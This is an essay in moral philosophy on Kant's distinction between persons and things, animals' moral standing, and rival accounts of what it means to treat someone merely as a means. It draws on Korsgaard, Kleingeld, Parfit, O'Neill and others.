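# Ends in themselves and mere means: Kant's distinction as a test of which beings count morally

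## Kant's division of beings into persons and things

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) sought to find and establish the supreme principle of morality. There he divided beings into persons and things. Persons are ends in themselves, and no one may use them merely as means. Things have worth only so far as they serve some purpose, and we may use them as we please. Under this division, every animal other than the human being is a thing, and much of the later debate about the division concerns that result.

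The division sorts beings by moral standing. A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. Someone who smashes a borrowed violin wrongs the owner, not the violin. On Kant's view, one cannot wrong a sheep either.

The central passage is in the book's second section (4:428 in the standard German edition). Beings that exist through nature and not through our will have "only a relative worth as means" if they lack reason, and Kant calls them things. He calls rational beings persons, "because their nature already marks them out as ends in themselves". An end in itself is a being whose existence has worth that does not depend on its usefulness or on anyone's wanting it. "Thing" is a technical term here, as *Kant's Treatment of Animals* points out, so Kant can call an animal a thing without confusing it with an inanimate object. Christine Korsgaard,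 a Kantian who has written at length on animals, traces the distinction to Roman law in *Kantian Ethics, Animals, and the Law* (2013). Roman law divides the world into persons, who have rights and obligations, and property, which exists for persons to use. She thinks Kant followed this tradition knowingly.

An inherited vocabulary is no argument, but Kant has one. He is looking for the ground of a categorical imperative, a command that binds every rational being whatever that being happens to want. An end that matters only to people with certain desires can bind only those people, so a categorical imperative needs something of absolute worth behind it. Kant goes through the candidates:

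- The objects we desire will not do, because their worth would vanish if the desires did.
- The desires themselves will not do either. They are sources of need, and Kant thinks any rational being would wish to be free of them.
- Natural beings without reason have only relative worth.
- That leaves rational beings. If their worth were conditional too, nothing would have absolute worth, and reason would have no supreme practical principle.

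The third step, which excludes non-rational beings, has the least support. Kant gives reasons for excluding desires and their objects, but he only asserts that non-rational beings are excluded too. A few lines later he offers a positive ground, but only for rational nature. He argues that each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same ground, so the principle holds for all of them. He presents part of this argument as a postulate, to be proved in the book's last section.

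Rational nature, in this argument, is the capacity to act on principles and to set ends for reasons. Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, distinguishes it from intelligence, which she defines as the ability to learn from experience. A puppy that learns to avoid porcupines after meeting one shows intelligence. A rational animal is also aware that it fears the porcupine and is inclined to run, so it can ask whether it should run.

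### The Formula of Humanity

Kant derives a command from the claim that rational nature is an end in itself. Philosophers call this command the Formula of Humanity (4:429). It requires each of us to use humanity, in our own person and in everyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

"Use" is Kant's own verb, though Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's older translation of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* softens it to "treat". To use someone, or treat him as a means, is to involve him intentionally in the pursuit of one's own end. People do this to each other routinely, and Korsgaard gives the examples of the cab driver who takes you to the airport, the doctor who treats your illness and the relative who lends you money. Nobody does wrong in these cases, because Kant's prohibition applies only to using someone "merely" as a means. What makes use "mere" use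 is disputed; on Korsgaard's reading, it is using a person in a way to which she could not possibly consent.

The formula also imposes a positive duty to help others. Kant observes that humanity could survive if people neither harmed nor helped one another, but this would be only a negative agreement with humanity as an end in itself. If another person is an end in himself, I must also make his ends my own as far as possible. The formula covers humanity in one's own person too, and Kant uses it to argue against suicide and against neglecting one's talents.

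### Dignity, price and the kingdom of ends

Kant restates the contrast between persons and things as one between dignity and price (4:434–435). Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent without loss, whereas something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve general human needs, while wit and a lively imagination have what Kant calls an affective price because they please our taste. Keeping promises and being benevolent on principle have an inner worth that usefulness does not increase.

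The consequence for animals is severe. If a sheep has only a price, another sheep or a sum of money can replace it. Nothing can replace a shepherd, and no number of sheep could outweigh him, because Kant holds that dignity cannot be weighed against price.

Kant writes that dignity belongs to morality, and to humanity only so far as it is capable of morality. In the notes to his translation of the *Groundwork*, Allen Wood explains that Kant elsewhere separates the capacity to set ends and organise them into a happy life from the capacity to give oneself moral laws and be responsible for following them. Kantians disagree over which of these capacities makes a being an end in itself.

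Kant calls the community of such beings the kingdom of ends, or "realm of ends" in Wood's translation. It is a systematic union of rational beings under common laws, and it includes both the beings and the ends each of them sets. Kant admits that it is only an ideal. Its members make the laws and are also subject to them. It may also have a head, who makes the laws and is subject to no one else's will, but only a being without needs and with unlimited powers could fill that role. Wood finds the model in Leibniz's "city of God", and Korsgaard compares Kant's version to a constitutional democracy in which every citizen has a say in making the laws.

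A sheep has no say in this legislature. But if a shepherd makes the sheep's welfare one of his ends, the other members have some reason to care about it, for his sake.

### Who counts, and how we must treat them

Kant uses one idea to explain both who has moral standing (rational beings) and how we must treat them (by respecting their choices and furthering their ends). These are separate claims, but they fit together so well that this is easy to miss. Jeff Sebo's *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) combines them in its account of Kant's position: to count directly is to be an end in itself, a being that all rational agents must respect because of its value.

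Korsgaard gives an example in which people value someone as an end but do not treat him as Kant says we must treat a person. They might cherish and guard a prince, or a child whom some religion takes for the embodiment of its god, yet never let him do what he chooses. So saying that a being has worth does not settle what we owe it. A sheep has no plan of life for us to respect, but we may still owe it something.

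Korsgaard explains the general difficulty by distinguishing natural categories from normative ones. "Human being", "animal" and "inanimate object" are natural categories, and we find out by observation what falls under them. "Person" and "thing" are normative categories, which we use to mark how something should be treated. To move from a natural category to a normative one, we need what she calls a bridge-claim, such as the claim that every human being is to be treated as a person. We may learn by observation that a sheep cannot reason about its duties, but we need a bridge-claim to conclude that we may skin it.

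Reason does seem necessary for one part of what Kant means by a person, which is having obligations. Korsgaard argues that we cannot intelligibly assign obligations to a being that cannot decide what it ought to do and act on that decision. But Kant's "person", like the Roman lawyer's, has both rights and obligations, and an animal's lack of obligations counts against its moral standing only if a being cannot have rights without obligations. Korsgaard thinks the sheep is one of many cases that fit the division poorly. Embryos, great works of art and ecosystems could hardly have both rights and obligations, yet most people hesitate to say that we may do whatever we like with them.

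### Reason, not species

Kant's formula of humanity uses "humanity" to mean rational nature, as Wood points out in his note on it, so Kant does not, at least in principle, favour our species because it is ours. In the preface to the *Groundwork* he insists that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings and not only for humans (4:389), and he later warns against deriving morality from any peculiarity of human nature (4:425). A rational Martian or a rational ape would therefore be a person, with the same dignity as a rational human.

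The claim that only humans pass the test is a further, factual claim. Kant makes it in passing in a 1784 essay, *Idea for a Universal History*, where he describes man "as the sole rational creature on earth". Korsgaard agrees with him about the facts but allows in *Fellow Creatures* that other animals on this planet may turn out to be rational, and that nobody can settle the matter by reflection alone. Evidence that some animal acts on reasons would show that the animal is a person by Kant's principle, but it wouldn't count against the principle. Someone who thinks a sheep counts morally even though it has no reason is rejecting the principle itself.

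### The sheep's pelt and the word "I"

In an essay of 1786, usually translated as *Conjectures on the Beginning of Human History*, Kant speculated about how human beings acquired reason and came to see the division between persons and things. His account loosely follows the book of Genesis. Reason first gives human beings desires beyond those of instinct, then some control over their impulses, then an expectation of the future. At the last step (8:114), a human being tells the sheep that nature gave it its pelt "not for your own use, but for mine", and takes the pelt to wear. From then on he sees animals as "means and instruments" and no longer as "fellow creatures".

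In Kant's story, a man claims a sheep's skin as his own. Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, changes "fleece" to "pelt" in the translation she quotes. The German *Pelz* allows either word, but a sheep survives the loss of its fleece, and she thinks the milder word weakens what Kant meant. She also points out that human beings in the story realise that they must treat one another as ends in themselves at the same moment as they realise that they need not treat the other animals that way. The story is weak evidence for the division between persons and things, because Kant offers it as conjecture and the man's claim to the skin does not show that he is entitled to it. It does show how closely Kant tied the elevation of human beings to the demotion of everything else.

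In the *Anthropology* (1798), Kant links the division to self-consciousness. A human being's ability to have the representation "I" "raises him infinitely above all the other beings on earth" and makes him a person (7:127, in the translation quoted in Craig's *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature*). Irrational animals are things, with which one may "deal and dispose at one's discretion". In the German text of §1, Kant adds that unity of consciousness keeps a human being one and the same person through every change he undergoes. The link to self-consciousness fits Kant's account of reason. To ask whether I should act on a desire, I have to recognise the desire as mine, and a creature with no thought of itself could not begin to ask this.

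Kant held that we have duties regarding animals, including a duty not to be cruel to them, but that we owe these duties to human beings.

### A desk, a sheep and a shepherd

The table below applies Kant's rule to three ordinary examples. It also shows whether each can suffer, though Kant does not use this to sort them.

| | Has reason | Can suffer | Kant's class | Kind of worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
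| Desk | No | No | Thing | Price |
| Sheep | No | Yes | Thing | Price |
| Shepherd | Yes | Yes | Person | Dignity |

Kant classes both a desk and a sheep as things. Somebody made the desk because somebody wanted it, and it loses its worth when nobody wants it any longer. The sheep exists by nature, and it would eat and flee on its own account even if people had never wanted its meat. Kant notices this difference, since his sentence about things is specifically about beings that do not owe their existence to our will, but he gives it no moral weight.

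Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, drew the line at sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the being that has them, which includes many animals. Utilitarians hold that we ought to promote the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and a sheep can be happy or miserable. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, published in 1789, Bentham wrote that the question is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

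1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) turns Bentham's question into a dilemma. Either the suffering of every being that can suffer deserves equal consideration, or some difference between all humans and all other animals makes it acceptable to inflict suffering on the animals but not on humans. Kant's candidate for this difference is rationality. Bentham had already questioned whether rationality separates all humans from all other animals, remarking that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Korsgaard would answer that the baby is a rational being whose reason has yet to develop, though she states this in *Fellow Creatures* without defending it.

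Bentham gave the sheep moral standing but rather modest protection, and did not infer that we must treat it like the shepherd. In the same footnote he accepted killing animals for food, because they do not spend years dreading their death and because a butcher can kill more quickly than nature does, but he found no reason to permit tormenting them. Utilitarianism also protects the shepherd less than Kant's view does. As Korsgaard points out, it allows us in principle to sacrifice a person against his will if enough others gain by it, and the Formula of Humanity does not.

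## What it means to treat someone merely as a means

Kant forbids us to use people "merely" as means, but he never defines the word. In the *Groundwork* he explains it with one short example, a man who borrows money on a false promise, and later philosophers have tried to derive a rule from it. Each rule so far seems to forbid something innocent or permit something wrong. All of them also assume that the being who is used counts morally, which is what a test of moral standing would have to establish.

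### Using someone

Treating a person merely as a means requires using him. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Derek Parfit (2002) gives two harmless examples of using someone: standing on a fellow climber's shoulders, as if he were a ladder, and asking him how to spell a word, as if he were a dictionary. A person can also benefit from someone without using him, as a runner does when she passes a stranger and enjoys his singing.

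Samuel Kerstein's *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, first considers a simple definition: you use someone if you intentionally do something to her in order to secure one of your ends. Under this definition, a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, knowing that bystanders will die too, does not use the bystanders, because he does nothing to them intentionally (though the bombing may still be wrong).

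The simple definition takes in too much. Suppose an usher at a concert sees a small child about to fall through a balcony railing and pushes a spectator aside to reach him. She has done something to the spectator for the sake of her end, yet it seems odd to say that she has used him. Kerstein's fuller account therefore has two conditions. You use another if and only if

1. you intentionally do something to or with the other in order to realise your end, and
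2. you intend the other's presence or participation to contribute to realising it.

The usher meets the first condition but not the second, because her plan would have gone better if the spectator had stayed at home. The traveller in Korsgaard's example, by contrast, needs the cab driver to get to the airport.

On this account, a doctor who treats a patient to save the patient's life is using him, since the treatment needs his body. Parfit finds this implausible. Others accept it and point out that a doctor may enter a patient in a drug trial partly for the patient's good. The disagreement matters because if helping someone is not using him, then rescuing someone can never be using him merely as a means.

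Pauline Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020), defines using someone in terms of the agent's own reasoning. She imagines a woman at a music festival who sits down in the dark on what she thinks is a large bag but is actually a man who has drunk himself into a coma. In her own reasoning the woman is using a bag, though an onlooker might say she is using the man as a seat. Kleingeld thinks Kant's prohibition concerns the agent's reasoning.

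### The false promise

In Kant's example (4:429–430), a man who needs money borrows it and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot "himself contain the end of this action". He adds that attacks on people's freedom and property make the point even clearer.

Kant gives two clues in the passage, one about agreement and one about ends, but does not say what kind of impossibility he has in mind. Most accounts develop one of the clues. Samuel Kahn argues in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* that the clue about agreement rests on a mistranslation. Kant's verb is *einstimmen*, which Kahn thinks is closer to "align" than to "consent". He collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and "consent" makes little sense in most of them, such as one where Kant speaks of happiness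 in *Einstimmung* with morality.

This weakens the case for reading consent into the sentence, but that reading does not depend on one verb alone. Kleingeld cites a transcript of lectures that Kant gave while writing the *Groundwork*. In it, Kant says that a servant hired by contract must be an end and not merely a means, and explains, "He must also will it."

### Sharing the end

On one reading of Kant's remark about ends, you treat someone merely as a means if he cannot share the end for which you use him. Thomas Hill, a Kantian philosopher, takes "cannot" to mean logical impossibility. Nobody can lend money while sharing the borrower's aim of keeping it, because lending involves expecting repayment. But on this interpretation, a mugger does not treat his victim merely as a means, because the victim could logically share his end. The victim might, by coincidence, have been planning to give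 the mugger $100 and have failed to recognise him.

In Korsgaard's version, another person cannot share your end if the way you act prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. The borrower's lie does this to the lender. Kerstein gives an example in which lost hikers follow a stranger down a mountain, staying out of his sight because they are embarrassed. The stranger also has no chance to choose whether to guide them, but it seems harsh to say that they treat him merely as a means.

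A more promising version appeals to rationality. Kant holds that anyone who wills an end must either will the necessary means within his power or give up the end, so it is irrational to pursue an end while also willing that someone thwart it. On this version, you cannot share my end if it would be irrational to pursue it alongside an end of your own that you would refuse to give up, even knowing what was at stake. Suppose a surgeon wants to take a healthy man's heart and lungs for transplant, and the man wants to attend his daughter's wedding. The man cannot rationally pursue both the transplant and the wedding, so if he would refuse to give up the wedding, the surgeon would be treating him merely as a means.

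Competitors in a contest are the hardest case for this account. Suppose two tennis players both want to finish the year as the top player. Each uses the other as an opponent to beat, and neither can share the other's end without willing her own defeat. The account implies that they treat each other merely as means even if both play fairly. A defender could reply that they share a wider end, such as having a good match. But the borrower and the lender might also share a wider end, such as using the money to cure cancer, and that would not excuse the borrower's lie.

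### Whether the other can consent

Onora O'Neill (2004), in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, develops the point about agreement by arguing that to use someone as a mere means is to involve him in a scheme of action to which he "could not in principle consent". If I cash a cheque, the bank teller and I use each other, but each of us consents to our part. The lender cannot consent to his part in the false promise because he does not know what it is. Kahn explains that even if I see through your lie and give you $20 anyway, I have consented to giving you the money but not to being deceived, because you haven't deceived me. Coercion also rules out consent, since a mugger will take your wallet whether or not you agree.

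Suppose a jogger collapses in a park and a passer-by gives her CPR. She is unconscious and cannot consent, so the rescue seems to break the rule. An obvious fix is to count someone as treated merely as a means only if *you* made her unable to consent, but this would imply that a man who assaults a woman whom somebody else has drugged does not treat her merely as a means.

The repaired rule also condemns some lies that we ought to tell. In Parfit's example, you ask me whether Grey committed a murder. If I tell you the truth, you will be unable to hide what you know, and Grey will kill you too. I cannot get your consent to the lie without revealing it, but Parfit says he would be "a moral idiot" to think that this made the lie wrong.

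O'Neill can answer the jogger case because her test applies to the agent's maxim, the principle on which he acts. The jogger could agree to a principle of reviving people who collapse, even though she can't say so at the moment. Kleingeld objects that a test of maxims also counts cases in which nobody is used. If I let you drown on a principle of never helping anyone, you cannot agree to my principle while you are shouting for help, but I have not used you.

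Parfit interprets "cannot" differently, because people who say they cannot possibly consent to a proposal usually mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse. He therefore suggests that Kant's principle forbids treating people in ways to which they could not *rationally* consent. If rescuers can save either a stranger's life or your leg, you could rationally agree to lose the leg, but the stranger could not rationally agree to die so that you can keep it. So the rescuers should save the stranger, whether or not you agree.

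This gives the right answer about the leg but an alarming one about organs. Parfit holds that we often have sufficient reason to choose what is impartially best, even when it requires a great sacrifice from us. If so, a healthy patient could rationally consent to die so that his organs could save five people. As Kerstein points out, a surgeon who took them might then not be treating the patient merely as a means, even if the patient was begging for his life. This is a serious failure, because Kantians invoke the prohibition to rule out exactly this kind of act.

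### Making use conditional on consent

Kleingeld asks instead whether the agent cares about consent in the right way. On her account, an agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if

1. she uses the other as a means to her ends
2. without making this use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on the other's consent, where
3. "consent" means genuine, actual consent to this particular use.

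The second clause addresses a problem for simpler rules about actual consent. Suppose a genocidal dictator selects members of a persecuted group for dangerous medical experiments. One victim, a committed utilitarian, consents because he thinks the results will help many people. His consent makes no difference to the dictator, who would have used him anyway. On Kleingeld's account, she uses him merely as a means, just as she uses the others, which seems right.

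The unconscious jogger is again a problem here, because she has not actually consented to anything. Kleingeld first answered that the rescuer does not use her, and so cannot use her merely as a means. Kerstein's two conditions suggest that he does use her, because he needs her body to be there. Kerstein also gives a harder case, in which a doctor can save an unconscious emergency patient only with an experimental treatment, and so enrols him in a study of that treatment. This doctor plainly uses the patient, who has not consented.

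Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, replies that we may presume that such people consent to life-saving treatment unless we learn otherwise. Consent to treatment does not cover research, so the doctor should ask about the study as soon as possible and exclude the patient's data if he refuses. This is sensible medical practice, but it changes the theory by accepting presumed consent in place of actual consent, and the theory now needs an account of when we may presume consent.

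Kerstein's survey includes a more trivial example, from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, that is harder to answer in this way. Someone moves so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She uses him without asking, and presumably would even if he disliked it, yet she seems to do nothing wrong.

Kleingeld's account also distinguishes what a person does from the principle on which he does it. Suppose a man searches parks for joggers to revive because he wants to be famous, and lets people die when saving them would not make him famous. When he revives a jogger, he uses her merely as a means, and his principle is impermissible. Reviving her is still "in accord with duty", as are the fair prices of Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only because honesty is profitable.

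### Regarding someone as a tool

Another of Parfit's proposals, in *On What Matters* (2011), takes "merely" literally. He says roughly that we treat someone merely as a means if we use him and regard him as a tool, ignoring his well-being and moral claims and being ready to treat him in whatever way best serves our aims. A kidnapper who would do anything to her victim for money fits this description well.

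If treating someone merely as a means is regarding them as a mere tool, then a gangster buying coffee treats the barista this way. He sees her as a device for producing coffee and would hurt her if that suited him, but it doesn't, so he pays and leaves. Parfit concludes that the gangster treats her merely as a means but does nothing wrong, so treating someone this way is not always wrong. The definition also leaves out some acts that Kant condemned. Kerstein notes that a false promiser might refuse to cheat a lender whom the loss would bankrupt. He does not regard the lender he does cheat as a mere tool, but his false promise is still the kind of act Kant condemned.

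Parfit tries to repair the principle. As *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) recounts, he first extends it to people who come close to treating others merely as means, such as those who give their victims a little consideration. He then restricts it to acts that are also likely to harm the person, so that an egoist who saves a life for a reward no longer violates it. With that restriction, it is unclear how much the attitude matters beyond the harm.

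### Violating a duty

Melissa Seymour Fahmy defines mere use in moral terms rather than trying to avoid them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states her account, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and this use violates a duty X owes to Y. The table compares the five main accounts on three of the cases above.

| You treat another merely as a means if you use him and... | False promise | CPR on the jogger | Gangster's coffee |
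|---|---|---|---|
| he cannot rationally share your end | Yes | No | No |
| he cannot consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| you do not make the use conditional, on principle, on his consent | Yes | No, if we may presume consent | Yes |
| you regard him as a mere tool | Only if the borrower has no scruples | No, if the rescuer cares about her | Yes |
| the use violates a duty you owe him | Yes | No | No |

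The duty account does best on these cases. It also handles contests, since a fair player violates no duty to her opponent. And it can explain how someone might wrong a person who consents. In one of Kerstein's cases, a rich man offers to pay for the education of a poor woman's children if she becomes his personal slave, and she accepts with full understanding. If he has a duty to her not to exploit her need, her consent does not necessarily release him from it.

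But the account does well because it assumes we already know what X owes Y. We need to know this before we can tell whether X uses Y merely as a means, so the account can't help anyone who is unsure what we owe a person. A review of Kerstein's *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defends this general approach, on the ground that Kantian principles need moral content if we are to apply them intelligently. That may be right, but then the prohibition helps us organise our duties more than it helps us discover them.

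Fahmy also objects to Kleingeld that a thief who takes a shopping bag from a car may never think about the bag's owner, so it is unclear in what sense he uses her. Kleingeld answers that a person's property is so closely tied to her that using it without her consent is using her, much as taking her kidney would be.

### The agent's view and the other's

Accounts of mere use also differ over whose situation determines whether it has occurred. On a patient-focused account, this depends on the person being acted on, such as whether he in fact consents. On an agent-focused account, it depends on the person acting, such as whether she could reasonably believe that he consents.

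Patient-focused and agent-focused accounts can lead to different verdicts when somebody is mistaken. In another of Kerstein's examples, a salesman threatens to reveal a colleague's secret unless she gives him some sales leads. She takes the threat for a bad joke, since everyone already knows the secret, and gladly hands over leads to which he was entitled anyway. Because she consents, he can count as not having treated her merely as a means on a patient-focused account, but not on an agent-focused one, since he had every reason to think that he was forcing her.

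In an example from Kleingeld, a careful researcher believes that a volunteer has consented to an experiment, but later discovers that the volunteer's identical twin signed in her place. Kleingeld thinks that the researcher did not use the volunteer merely as a means. But a mistake excuses an agent only if the agent is not to blame for it. A man who ignores a woman's visible discomfort and tells himself that she consents to sex still uses her merely as a means.

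Whether a possible-consent account is patient-focused or agent-focused also affects which counterexamples succeed against it. Kerstein once argued against possible-consent accounts with the example of a cab driver whom someone has hypnotised so that he cannot refuse a fare. The passenger doesn't know this and seems to do no wrong. Kahn replies that the example works only against patient-focused versions, and that O'Neill and Korsgaard both hold agent-focused ones.

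### Whether the prohibition is absolute

Kant thinks that using someone merely as a means is always wrong, whatever good would come of it. Kerstein thinks it is wrong only *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a strong reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh that one. In his encyclopedia entry, he imagines that we could save a million people from a nuclear fire by using one person without giving him a chance to refuse. Many people would allow this. In a smaller case, a man escapes two muggers by shoving one into the other, using him without his permission.

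The *Notre Dame* reviewer says that Kerstein's retreat "sets off alarm bells", because Kant treats humanity as the source of a distinctive class of reasons, not as one value to weigh against others. Kleingeld keeps the absolute prohibition and reads Kant as holding that using a person against his objections is never justified, even for an end that morality requires. On her reading, we should still pursue such an end, but only in a permissible way. In her 2020 article she explains what Kant's prohibition means and leaves its defence for another occasion, so she does not answer the case of the million there.

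The plausibility of an absolute ban on mere use depends on what counts as mere use. If every use to which the other person cannot consent counts, the ban is very hard to believe, as the case of the man with the muggers shows. Fahmy's account makes the ban easier to accept, but only because it shifts the dispute to whether we still owe the one person a duty not to use him when a million lives depend on using him.

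### Wronging someone without using him

Kant requires us to do more than avoid using people merely as means. Someone who shows contempt for others may not be using them, but Kant holds that he still fails to treat them as ends in themselves. Someone who walks past a drowning man out of indifference fails in the same way.

Kleingeld shows that you can do someone the same damage whether you use her merely as a means or only fail to treat her as an end. Suppose chemical waste from your mine poisons your neighbour's well. If you chose her land as a convenient dump without asking her, you used her merely as a means. If you never thought about where the waste would go, you did not use her, but you still failed to treat her as an end.

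*The Use of the Formula of Humanity*, a reply to Kleingeld, points out that Kant's verb "use" governs both halves of his formula. If the ban on mere use covers only people we use, then the command to treat people as ends would seem to cover only them too, and we would have no positive duties to anyone else. Kleingeld answers that only the closing phrase, "never merely as a means", concerns using. Kant's example of a man who refuses to help people in need supports her, because Kant thinks the man violates the formula without using anyone.

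### What the accounts presuppose

Kerstein's survey deliberately leaves open who the "others" are whom we must not treat merely as means. It mentions human embryos, people in a persistent vegetative state, chimpanzees and dolphins as cases to settle elsewhere. We cannot settle these cases by applying any of the accounts.

Under one rule, you treat another merely as a means if the other cannot consent. A desk cannot consent to holding up a lamp, but putting one there doesn't wrong the desk. So we can't conclude anything from a being's inability to consent until we know that we needed its consent. Kleingeld's rule has the same limit, since no one makes the use of a desk conditional on the desk's agreement. Fahmy's account explicitly assumes that we can owe duties to the being used, because a use can't violate a duty to that being otherwise. If we owe a sheep nothing, no use of it is mere use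 in her sense.

On Parfit's account, a being can be treated merely as a means as long as it has a well-being that someone could ignore. This is a weaker requirement than in the other accounts, and Parfit introduces the idea with an example of two scientists and their laboratory animals. But ignoring a being's well-being wrongs it only if its well-being counts for its own sake, and whether an animal's does is the question in dispute.

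Accounts based on consent assume that a being has certain capacities as well as moral standing. Kleingeld says that genuine consent requires a person who is competent, mature enough and properly informed. O'Neill limits the prohibition to "rational or autonomous" creatures, though she allows that these might include angels or apes. We can ask what an unconscious adult would say if she woke, but a newborn has no settled will to consult in this way. If we apply a consent rule strictly to a being that can never consent, every use of it is mere use, however gentle, but restricting the rule to beings that can consent leaves it with no protection from the rule at all. To choose between these results, we need to know what gives a being standing, and Kant's answer is his claim about rational nature.

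## Which capacity makes a being an end in itself

For Kant, a being has moral standing if it has rational nature, which he also calls humanity. But rational nature includes several capacities. A con man can plan months ahead, see that his plan is wrong, and carry it out anyway. Some of Kant's readers think the con man is an end in himself because he can plan, and others because he could have done right. Still others think he is not an end in himself, because he didn't do right.

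Kant's use of the word "humanity" makes this harder to settle. Wood's *Kantian Ethics* (2008) explains that in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant uses "humanity" only for the capacity to set ends and pursue happiness, and calls the capacity for moral self-government "personality" (6:26). If "humanity" has this narrow sense in the Formula of Humanity, the con man's planning is enough to make him an end in himself. But Kant wrote the formula eight years earlier and may have used the word more broadly there.

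### The capacity to set ends

Thorpe points out in *Kant, Guyer, and Tomasello on the Capacity to Recognize the Humanity* (2018) that Korsgaard's early work and Wood's both identify humanity with agency. Korsgaard took "humanity" to mean "the power of free rational choice". Both rely on Kant's remark in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that humanity is characterised by the capacity to set an end, "any end whatsoever".

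Setting an end is more than wanting something. Someone who sets out to learn the piano accepts that she should practise, even on evenings when she would rather not. Wood argues that she treats her own reason as an authority on what is good, and so must esteem herself as a rational being. Korsgaard's regress argument starts from a similar thought. Her end need not be wise or decent. Wood reads Kant as holding that all rational beings, "clever or stupid, even good or evil", have equal worth, so even a con man is an end in himself.

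Some animals also seem to be candidates. Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, observes that many animals set ends from inclination and pursue them, often creatively. Wood excludes them by requiring a being to set its ends *according to reason*. A sheep heading for better grass has a goal, but on Kant's view the goal comes from instinct, and the sheep never judges that the grass is worth having.

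Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, thinks that the ability to set ends isn't enough to make a being an end in itself. He cites a passage (6:434) in which Kant compares human beings with the other animals and says that understanding and the ability to set ends give a human being only "an outer value due to his usefulness", which is a price. This is awkward for Korsgaard and Wood, who single out the capacity to set ends. They can point to a line in the *Groundwork* (4:437) where Kant says that rational nature differs from the rest of nature by setting itself an end. Bader replies that "an end" is singular and refers to one particular end that morality sets for us, but this reading relies heavily on the noun being singular.

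### The capacity for morality

Bader holds that a being is an end in itself if it is capable of acting morally. John Rawls, Thomas Hill, Barbara Herman and O'Neill also make this capacity essential to humanity. Their best textual evidence is Kant's statement (4:435) that humanity has dignity insofar as it is capable of morality.

A hypothetical alien illustrates how this differs from setting ends. It always finds the most efficient way to get whatever it happens to want, but "that would be wrong" means nothing to it. Kant allows for such a being in the *Religion*, where he says that a being might have reason that cannot move it to act on moral grounds alone. If setting ends is enough to make a being an end in itself, we may not use the alien merely as a means, whereas on Bader's account the alien is a thing.

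Wood doubts that there could be such an alien. To set ends by reason, a being must be free from compulsion by its impulses, and Kant argues that a being with this freedom also has the capacity to give itself laws. If Kant is right, the two capacities always occur together, so the dispute is about why a being has moral standing, not which beings have it.

Thorpe thinks many accounts of moral capacity demand too much intellect. He requires only that a being can recognise others as ends and enter into an ethical community with them, which it might do without language. He draws on work by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who found that children develop the capacity to pursue shared goals between about six months and two years of age. So Thorpe would include some babies who can't yet talk, and he leaves open whether any other animals qualify. But he thinks Kant might have to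 exclude psychopaths and some people with severe brain damage.

### A good will

Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, sets the bar much higher. He argues that the end in itself is a good will, meaning the will of someone who is actually committed to morality. Kant opens the *Groundwork* by saying that only a good will is good without qualification, and later says that only humanity is an end in itself. Dean thinks that these claims are about the same thing:

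1. An end in itself has value for every rational being, whatever that being happens to want.
2. If something's value doesn't depend on what anyone wants, it has that value in all possible circumstances.
3. To have value in all possible circumstances is to be good without qualification.
4. Only a good will is good without qualification, so only a good will is an end in itself.

Joshua Glasgow, whom Dean is answering, thinks this confuses two kinds of worth. For Glasgow, calling something good means we want to preserve it, promote it or bring it about. A person isn't good in that sense, because he already exists and Kant says we must think of the end in itself "not as an end to be produced" (4:437). So anyone with the relevant rational capacity is an end in himself, whether he uses it well or badly. Glasgow adds that, in his statement about dignity, Kant requires only that we be *capable* of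 morality, as the con man is.

Dean replies that Kant uses the same German word, *Wert*, for the worth of a good will and the worth of humanity, and calls both absolute. He also says that *fähig* ("capable") often describes an ability someone has shown, as when we call someone a capable carpenter. Finally, he asks why anyone should develop a capacity for good character if the bare capacity already has the highest possible value. This last argument isn't convincing. Similarly, a citizen has full voting rights whether or not she votes, yet she may still have a duty to vote.

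If Dean's reading settles who has moral standing, the Formula of Humanity does not protect the con man. Bader holds that the moral law governs relations within a single group, so it binds exactly the beings it protects. If wicked people dropped out of the group, they would no longer have to respect anyone else. Duties to oneself would also lead to a contradiction, because anyone who violated one would acquire a bad will, stop being an end in himself, and so not have violated the duty after all.

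### Dignity as a status

Bader thinks that dignity is a status, like citizenship, and that Korsgaard, Wood and many others are wrong to treat it as a value. Values, on his view, belong to states of affairs that we can bring about, such as someone's being happy. If humanity had value in this way, we ought to violate one person's dignity whenever that would prevent several other violations. Robert Nozick remarked that Kant would then have written, "So act as to minimize the use of humanity simply as a means." But a person already exists, so he isn't something to bring about, and his existence limits what I may do.

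Bader explains this limit through another of Kant's formulas, to act only on maxims that we could will as universal law. To apply it, we need to know whom "universal" covers. If I deceive you, my maxim must be one you could also act on towards me, but no such condition applies when I chop wood. Having dignity means belonging to the group whose members must be able to act on my maxims towards me in this way.

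This also changes Kant's argument that only rational beings can be ends in themselves. If an end in itself must already exist, desires were never candidates, and Kant needs to consider only inanimate things, non-rational animals and rational beings. Bader is right that this list is complete, but that gives us no reason to exclude animals. He says that animals have wishes and that we can ignore them. The second claim follows if the moral law protects only the beings it binds, but Kant's critics dispute that condition.

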